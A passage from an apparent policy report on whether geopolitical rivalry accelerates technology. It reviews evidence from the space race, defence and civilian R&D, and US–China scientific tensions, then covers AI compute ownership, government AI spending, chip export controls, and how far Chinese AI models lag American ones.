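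Kantor and Whalley followed individual inventors through their patents and found that those in space industries moved towards the places where NASA's work was. This was another, less visible drawback of the programme, because the inventions they would have made at home came later or not at all.

### Studies that find larger effects

Rivalry also drives defence research, which is larger and more permanent than the Moon programme was. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that when a government spends 10 per cent more on research in an industry, companies in that industry increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. This contradicts critics who have long argued that defence research takes engineers away from civilian work.

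The study used two sets of data, one on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years and the other on French firms. To isolate money that came for military reasons, it multiplied each country's total defence research budget by a fixed share for each industry. For example, if aerospace's share is 40 per cent and textiles' share is 1 per cent, an extra $1 billion in the budget predicts $400 million more for aerospace and $10 million more for textiles. The total budget changes with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, so the prediction should not depend on which industry has good ideas that year.

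In the working-paper version, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) estimate that the roughly $3.0 billion the US government spent on defence research in aerospace in 2002 drew in another $1.9 billion from companies. Across all industries, American companies spent $85 billion more on research than they would have without government defence research. More defence research in the American chemical industry also raised private research in the German chemical industry.

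The effect on productivity was much smaller. Defence research spending in the United States rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the attacks of 11 September, and the working paper estimates that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The estimates for French firms were too imprecise to be conclusive. Higher research spending also doesn't necessarily mean more research. If the supply of specialised engineers is limited, some of the extra private money may have gone into higher salaries for people who would have done the work anyway.

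The Second World War provides the strongest evidence of lasting benefits. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency through which the US government paid for wartime research at companies and universities. The funding started clusters of technology firms across the country, with more start-ups and more high-tech jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the clusters sustained themselves because inventors and firms do better near others in the same field.

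That is a much longer reach than anything Kantor and Whalley found for NASA. But a cluster can grow by attracting people who would have invented things elsewhere, so the growth of the favoured places doesn't measure how much invention the country gained. A world war is also an extreme form of rivalry, and the government could direct scientists to its own problems on a scale that no peacetime race has matched.

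In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy instead of comparing places. They found 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019, and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 changes made in response to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. Most of the rest had long-term aims, such as closing the supposed missile gap, reaching the Moon and fighting cancer. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, controlling for past research, business conditions and share prices.

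Civilian research produced large but slow gains in productivity. Productivity did not change for several years, but after 8 to 15 years it was about 0.2 per cent higher for every 1 per cent added to the government's stock of research. Patents, science doctorates and technical books increased first, as one would expect if the money had produced new knowledge. Part of the 0.2 per cent came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the meantime.

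Without that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the annual return on civilian research at 140 to 210 per cent. The stock of civilian government research has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 per cent costs 0.039 per cent of GDP. That increase raises output by about 0.06 per cent a year, a return of roughly 154 per cent (0.06 divided by 0.039).

They found no such gain for defence research. Productivity rose somewhat between the second and eighth years and then fell back, and the estimates were too uncertain to show much about the long run. This weakens the case that an arms race speeds up technology in general. The high returns came from civilian research, much of which, such as the study of heart disease, had nothing to do with rivalry.

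### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the money bought. When Congress gives civilian agencies an extra dollar, up to 32 cents goes to basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Up to 66 cents of an extra dollar for defence goes to developing and improving products. Basic research has more unplanned uses, and other people can build on it, whereas much defence research is secret. NASA's contractors were also mainly building things, which fits Kantor's view of the programme as industrial policy.

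The estimated effect of defence spending on private research also depends on how long after the spending it is measured. Moretti and colleagues relate private research to what the government spent the year before. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that defence money draws in private money at first, about 85 cents for each dollar after five years, but by the end of their 15 years private research is up to 88 cents lower than it would otherwise have been. Both results could be right if companies bring research forward during a military build-up and then cut back. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used 125 years of American data and found that military spending eventually raises productivity because it shifts public money towards research. Fifteen years may be too short for a secret technology to reach civilian firms.

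The conflicting results on NASA are the hardest to explain. When Fieldhouse and Mertens use only the changes in NASA's budget, they still find that productivity rises by about 0.2 per cent, though more slowly. Kantor and Whalley find no such gain. Their comparison between counties can't detect a benefit that reaches every county equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites. Fieldhouse and Mertens's comparison between years can, but it may also pick up whatever else was changing in the decades after Apollo. NASA's budget had only one enormous rise and fall, so the national estimate depends heavily on a single episode. Neither study is strong enough to refute the other, and the safest conclusion is that any wider benefits of the Moon programme were not concentrated among the firms and places that got the money.

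### How much time the money saved

None of these economists tried to measure acceleration, but one can convert the productivity gains they found into time. If productivity normally grows by 1 per cent a year, a gain of 0.2 per cent puts the economy about ten weeks ahead of where it would have been.

By this standard, the defence research that followed 11 September saved almost no time. Even if the extra 0.005 percentage points of annual growth had lasted ten years, productivity would have ended up only 0.05 per cent higher, which is 18 days of normal growth. The estimated gains from civilian research are larger. The CHIPS and Science Act, a US law of 2022 whose supporters pointed to competition with China, authorised large increases in research funding. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* estimates that, if Congress provided all the money, these increases would raise productivity by 0.2 to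 0.4 per cent after seven years or more, equal to two and a half to five months of growth. If additional civilian research raised the government's total stock of research by 10 per cent, the gain would be a little over a year of growth, by Fieldhouse and Mertens's direct estimate.

These figures are averages over an entire economy. A programme that concentrates on one technology can speed it up by much more than these averages without affecting national productivity, as Apollo probably did. The figures are better evidence against the broader claim that rivalry makes technology as a whole advance much faster.

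### What tension with China has cost science

Rivalry can also cut researchers off from one another, and the United States and China have provided a test since 2018. That year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, began investigating scientists it suspected of hiding ties to China. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to 2022, led to the prosecution of several academics.

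Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, followed the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, particularly when influential papers were given more weight. The decline was steepest in fields that had relied most on NIH money and on work with China. The comparison group is sensible, but the last two years of data fall in the pandemic, which disrupted travel to China more than to most places.

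*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose another English-speaking country instead, so they were not lost to science. Researchers in China also began citing American work much less, with no clear harm to their own output. The measurable loss was among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, whose productivity fell by 2 to 6 per cent. If they made up a tenth of American researchers, that would reduce the country's total research output by 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

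Chinese science suffered too, according to *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023). After the China Initiative began, the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans fell, and it fell most for the most productive of them. These researchers also moved towards more basic research, which might partly make up for the loss in the long run.

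The losses look modest so far, but they are probably incomplete. A student who did not come to the United States in 2019 would have begun independent research only some years later. Counts of papers and citations also miss joint projects that laboratories never started. And if research in one country encourages research in the same industry elsewhere, as Moretti and colleagues found, governments that close their borders to ideas lose some of the benefit of their rivals' spending. None of these studies examines AI separately. AI researchers need less shared equipment than biologists and can often read each other's work online the day it appears, so they may suffer less from the loss of formal collaboration, though perhaps just as much from the loss of people.

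### What carries over to AI

The space race succeeded because engineers knew fairly well what they had to build. In 1961 nobody had a rocket that could take people to the Moon, but the physics was long established, and NASA could divide the problem among contractors. In 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the Moon. His programme paid for a great deal of good biology, but more than fifty years later cancer is still one of the leading causes of death, because scientists could not know in advance which discoveries they needed, however much money they had.

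A race should therefore hasten transformative AI most if the remaining work is engineering, meaning that developers can get there mainly by training larger versions of existing systems. Extra data centres and power stations would then bring it closer, much as extra contractors brought the Moon landing closer. If developers still need a new idea, a crash programme may do little, and basic research would be the better investment. But by Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates, basic research that a government starts funding today would raise productivity between about 2034 and 2041. AI systems that do research themselves might shorten that delay, but the postwar data cannot show by how much.

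This distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It depends on one successful race, one disappointing campaign and Kantor's interpretation of finding no effect. The wartime agency that Gross and Sampat studied also funded applied work with urgent military goals, yet its work had lasting results well beyond the weapons it ordered.

Government money also mattered more in the 1960s. During the space race, American research spending was just under 3 per cent of GDP, of which the government paid for about 2 per cent and business 1. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*, notes that the total is now slightly higher and the two shares have reversed. A 10 per cent increase in government research spending would have raised the American total by nearly 7 per cent then and would raise it by about 3 per cent now, before any response from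 companies. In AI, where private spending far exceeds public spending, the direct effect would be smaller still.

Moretti and colleagues' finding that public money draws in private money is a poor guide to whether companies would make up the difference, because their rule is in percentages and gives absurd results when the government is a minor customer. Suppose companies spend 100 times as much on AI research as the government does. A 10 per cent increase in public money would then have to bring in 5 per cent more private money, or $50 for every public dollar. In the aerospace example, each public dollar drew in 64 cents. Aerospace firms had the government as a major customer and could use its money for laboratories they also needed for civilian work. A company that is already raising all the capital it wants for AI gains little from a grant. If it lacks skilled people, a government programme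 that hires them away may even slow it down.

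## Who is building AI computing capacity and why

In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the largest AI computers. Companies now own most of them and spend far more than any public programme. Whether rivalry between states adds computing capacity therefore depends mainly on why companies build it and how much governments influence them.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so researchers have to estimate the total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched company announcements, the TOP500 list and records of trained models for AI supercomputers that ran between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 systems, which they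 think provide only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs doubled. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 chips. It needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, though the cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The error range for performance growth is narrower, at 2.4- to 2.7-fold a year, but it reflects only the scatter among known systems and doesn't account for systems that nobody found.

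Epoch AI, where three of the four authors worked, has since added two other ways of counting. One uses company accounts, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei deliver. For most chips, the true number could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.5. *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, and sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but cannot distinguish them from chance.

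Epoch AI's other method uses satellite images. AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment covers the roof or the ground outside. Analysts count the fans, calculate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much electricity the computers use. They then divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Omaha, where seven cooling towers at a Google site implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts at first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. About 80 per cent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

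The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks contain the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, ITPro reports. Epoch AI estimates that this is 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. That implies a world total of about 34 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 53 million. The figure of more than 15 million that Tom's Hardware cited is therefore best read as a minimum. Estimates for single sites also vary. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the larger successor to Colossus, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in one version of its list and 1.48 million in another.

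Counting operations can also leave out improvements in how chips work together. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips.

Much of this capacity does little to advance AI. Epoch AI thinks most of it probably does not go to the companies developing the most advanced models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the world total. Companies use other chips to select advertisements, recommend videos or run older models. A government that added capacity for these uses would raise the total without bringing transformative AI much closer.

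### Owners and countries

Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of AI supercomputing rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The best private systems improved 2.7-fold a year and the best public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to about eightfold over six years. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 at the time, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus. The true private share is probably higher, since governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do.

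Ownership has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five American companies.

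Other estimates give China a larger share. Counting known machines by location, Pilz and colleagues put it at 15 per cent in March 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 10 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The ownership figure of 5 per cent leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at a third of China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because of the secrecy surrounding China's machines.

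China's own figure is fairly close to Epoch AI's. If the official 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the peak speed of about 2.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies a total of about 2 million by the end of 2025, and China has added chips since then. By either figure, China has less than a tenth of the world total of 34 million.

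The size of the American lead also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The American machines that Pilz and colleagues identified had about five times the capacity of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic. When they rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports, the ratio rose to nearly eight, presumably because more of China's chips lack a fast 8-bit mode. The European Union had less than half of China's capacity by that measure, and Japan now plays only a marginal role.

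### What governments are paying for

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Skinner quotes its aim of "global technology dominance" in AI. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that its director, Darío Gil, warned in April 2026 that the United States must not fall behind China. Most of the mission uses AI for research on problems such as fusion power and nuclear waste. It could speed up a good deal of science without making AI more capable.

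The Energy Department, which leads the Genesis Mission, awarded $320 million in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and offered another $293 million in March. Most of this money came from the department's regular budget, according to IFP, a science policy think tank. The Biden administration had planned a similar programme, so officials evidently wanted one before Trump gave it a more combative purpose. Other agencies joined in July 2026, and their commitments brought the total to more than $5 billion. The Defense Department alone expects to contribute $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

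The White House also requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. The money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy, according to Zhang (2026), *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. The same budget would cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by $1.1 billion and the National Science Foundation by $4.8 billion. Both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion, and a Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis-related work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. So far, competition with China has been a much weaker argument in Congress than competition with Japan was in 1983.

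The new machines are also small by commercial standards. Equinox, at Argonne, will have about 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. Each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so Equinox would have 2 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

The European Union runs "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and help using them. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on these and other supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. EuroHPC has signed a €387 million contract for one of the new machines, LUMI-AI, with Bull, which the French government recently renationalised. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund of public and private money for larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were B200s, a gigafactory would have about a fifth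 of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Japan is spending more on making chips than on running them. In November 2024 its government promised at least ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. The largest beneficiary is Rapidus, a new company that plans to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. FugakuNEXT, the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, should cost about ¥110 billion and start operating around 2030. Fujitsu is designing its main processors, but Nvidia will supply the accelerators.

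China also concentrates on chip-making. In May 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other investors set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Under a 2022 plan called "East Data, West Computing", the government also steers companies to build data centres in regions with cheap land and electricity.

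The table shows these sums in dollars alongside private investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, or roughly $440 billion a year. The estimate for the 96 tracked sites is their 15.1 gigawatts of computing power multiplied by Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Spending | Source of the money | Amount | Period |
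|---|---|---|---|
| US investment in AI infrastructure | Almost all private | $440 billion a year | Early 2026 |
| The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks | Mostly private | $570 billion | Total so far |
| Genesis Mission, agency commitments | Public | Over $5 billion | Mainly 2026 and 2027 |
| US AI supercomputers, requested | Public | $1.2 billion | 2027, rejected by both chambers |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | Public | $12 billion | 2021 to 2027 |
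| EU gigafactories | Public and private | $23 billion | Announced in 2025 |
| Japanese chips and AI | Public | $65 billion | To fiscal 2030 |
| China's third chip fund | Mostly public | $47 billion | From 2024 |
| China's AI fund | Mostly public | $8 billion | From 2025 |

If governments spent all the public and mixed sums over five years, they would spend about $32 billion a year, or 7 per cent of American investment. Without the Japanese programme and China's chip fund, which mostly support chip-making, the share would be about 2 per cent. These figures understate state support because they leave out tax breaks, cheap land and spending by China's state-owned telephone companies, which run many of its data centres.

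### Why companies would build anyway

AI computing grew fastest just after companies found that people would pay for AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 32,000 chips of its H100 family in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The United States had restricted chip sales to China weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so going by the dates alone, the growth could have been a response to rivalry. But ChatGPT's success gave American companies an obvious reason to buy more chips, while the restrictions gave them little reason to do so.

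Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, larger machines produce better AI, and better AI attracts customers and more investment. This cycle can run without government help. Their classification supports this account, because they counted a project as private only if governments had supplied no more than a quarter of the money. Direct grants above that limit therefore can't explain the private share of 80 per cent, although cheaper forms of government help might have contributed.

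Companies also race one another. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. A company that falls behind may lose customers to a domestic competitor, which is a more immediate threat to its managers than a Chinese laboratory.

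The computing power sold each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024, or perhaps a little more slowly, even as governments became more involved. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan by OpenAI and its partners, at the White House. His administration published an AI plan that July and launched Genesis in November. If state rivalry drove much of the building, growth should have risen over this period. The lack of a rise is only weak evidence against this, because growth might have been slower without official support, and chip factories cannot expand quickly whatever the demand.

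Chinese companies have a weaker commercial motive. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. With less revenue to attract investors, they probably depend more on state support. Rivalry may therefore explain a larger share of China's building than of America's, though China is building much less.

### What state support can add

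The effect of government help depends on which resource is scarce. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main limit, because on current trends the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. If so, a government could speed up construction by approving power lines faster or opening its own land. Presidents Biden and Trump both issued orders in 2025 to do this, and the Energy Department offered companies sites at four of its facilities.

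But the tightest limit in 2026 was the supply of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington security think tank. New chip factories take years to build, so in the meantime a permit or a public contract mostly determines who gets the existing chips and where they go. For example, Nvidia and Oracle are the Energy Department's partners on two planned machines, Equinox and the larger Solstice (Department of Energy, 2026). Any scarce chips that go to Argonne for these machines are unavailable for a commercial data centre.

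This limit weakens over several years, because public orders add to demand and chipmakers invest in more factories when they expect high demand. Subsidies for chip factories could also eventually increase the world's supply. Even so, state support would have to be large to matter. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, an extra 10 per cent equals about five weeks of growth, and converting those weeks into an earlier date for transformative AI requires further assumptions.

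### Projects that governments changed

The president announced Stargate, but the money was private. The announcement cannot have started the project's first large site, in Abilene, Texas, because builders had already begun work there in June 2024. It may have helped the partners raise money or win permits for later sites.

The restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, is also weaker evidence of government influence than it looks. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years to match the power its data centres use. The owner, Constellation, later moved the planned restart from 2028 to 2027 because it expected an earlier connection to the grid. The Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion for the project in November 2025, after the Microsoft deal and the change of date. The loan made the restart cheaper but apparently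 did not cause it or set its date.

In Japan, a subsidy more clearly changed the size of a project. In 2023 the cloud company Sakura Internet planned to install about 2,000 Nvidia chips with government help. In 2024 the government offered up to ¥50 billion more, about half the cost of a larger plan, and the company raised its target to about 10,000 chips. Japanese officials wanted a domestic alternative to American cloud companies, so the subsidy was partly a response to competition from an allied country. Nvidia could not meet demand at the time, so other customers would almost certainly have bought the extra chips if Sakura had not.

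In April 2024 the United States offered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, up to $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona. TSMC then announced a third factory and raised its planned investment there from $40 billion to more than $65 billion. It might have built the same capacity in Taiwan without the grants, so it is unclear whether they will increase the world's supply of chips. American officials mainly wanted a supply that would survive a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Arizona factories could prevent a long delay in AI progress if that attack came, but in peacetime they may not speed it up.

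In China, the state has influenced where companies build. Huawei now has a large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the data-centre clusters designated in the 2022 plan. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Inner Mongolia and other regions were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These discounts probably add capacity, because Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work and would otherwise be less attractive. But Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if state support accounted for all of Huawei's output, it would add only a few per cent to the world's new capacity.

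### If private money runs short

Companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending at this rate. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, which would leave them more vulnerable if investors lost confidence. In August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI still thought money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic is one of the companies investors are keenest to fund, so others may find it harder to raise money.

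A shortage of private money would test whether fear of China is enough to keep AI construction going. Replacing a tenth of American investment would take about $44 billion a year in government money, roughly 90 times what the Senate draft offers for Genesis. The United States could afford this, since NASA's share of the federal budget at the peak of the space race would now be about $300 billion a year. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies, saying that others would take the place of any that failed. In October 2026 Congress was still funding the Energy Department at the previous year's level.

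State support could become more important as the machines get larger. If costs keep growing as they did from 2019 to 2025, the leading machine of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, almost 30 times the cost of Colossus. Few companies could pay for that without a reliable prospect of profit. A government that believed a rival was about to build one might pay anyway, adding capacity that the market would not have supplied.

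## Export controls as a natural experiment

Governments mostly compete in AI by trying to speed up their own side, but the United States is also using export controls to try to slow China down. Since October 2022, it has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to Chinese companies. The controls are only a rough natural experiment, because the rules have changed nearly every year and Chinese companies have found several ways around them.

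### Limits on chips, tools and rented computers

The US Commerce Department classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 runs at 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to sell China a chip that scores above a set limit, and the department can refuse to grant one. The law also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology.

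The 2022 rules also took account of how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers to fall just under the limits, and Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that it gave them practically the same results. The department took about a year to ban it. In October 2023 the department replaced the data-exchange limit with one on performance density (processing performance divided by chip area). It also restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop middlemen from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

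In 2025 the United States tightened some rules and loosened others. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, in April and allowed them again in July. In November it suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, and in exchange China suspended its controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. By January 2026 the Commerce Department was offering licences for some advanced chips, provided that a supplier shipped no more than half as many to China as to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026).

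Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries for Chinese companies, but did not expressly mention selling those companies computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained models in South-East Asian data centres, as Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports.

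A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s. At peak 16-bit speed, these would take 53 days to do the 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's V3 model, and almost three years to do the estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5. Real training runs are slower. The rule therefore still lets Chinese companies train smaller models abroad without a licence, but not the largest ones.

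### What China can make and smuggle

China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, and about a third of that may be smuggled chips, though the size of the smuggling trade is very uncertain. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China between April and July 2025. At $35,000 each, roughly what xAI's Colossus cost per chip, that would buy just under 30,000 chips. At this rate, smugglers would need more than five years to bring in a third of China's capacity. Newer chips offer more computing power for the money, which explains part of the discrepancy, but either smuggling was also faster at other times or one of the estimates is wrong.

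A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits China's own chip production. This memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Together these figures imply that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

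The limits on chip-making tools keep Chinese factories from using the most advanced methods, which helps explain why Huawei's processors are weaker. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice the average for the 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks. China can supply the power because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this can't make up for a shortage of chips.

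Software is another obstacle. Programs for Chinese chips tend to be unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Still, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek are building systems with Huawei. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

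### How far Chinese models lag

If chips determined everything, Chinese models would be far behind. Epoch AI measures the lag by combining scores on many tests into one index and checking how much later a Chinese model matched an American model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 in November 2025, but OpenAI's o3 had scored nearly 147 in April, so Moonshot was at least six and a half months behind.

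The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and statistically estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but other evaluators report similar lags, including in British tests of hacking skills (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026) and Epoch AI's latest comparison (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

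| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by Clark | Open and closed models at hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
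| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by Clark | Open and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The best open models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable proxy for China's. The table suggests that the lag shrank somewhat in early 2026, but evaluators' estimates differ by about as much as the lag has changed.

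Some tests suggest that China has nearly caught up. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic on the LiveBench test, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But models may have similar scores despite a large difference in ability if a test is too easy to separate the best ones. On a mathematics test in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5. On CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language, which it keeps private so that developers can't train for it, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.

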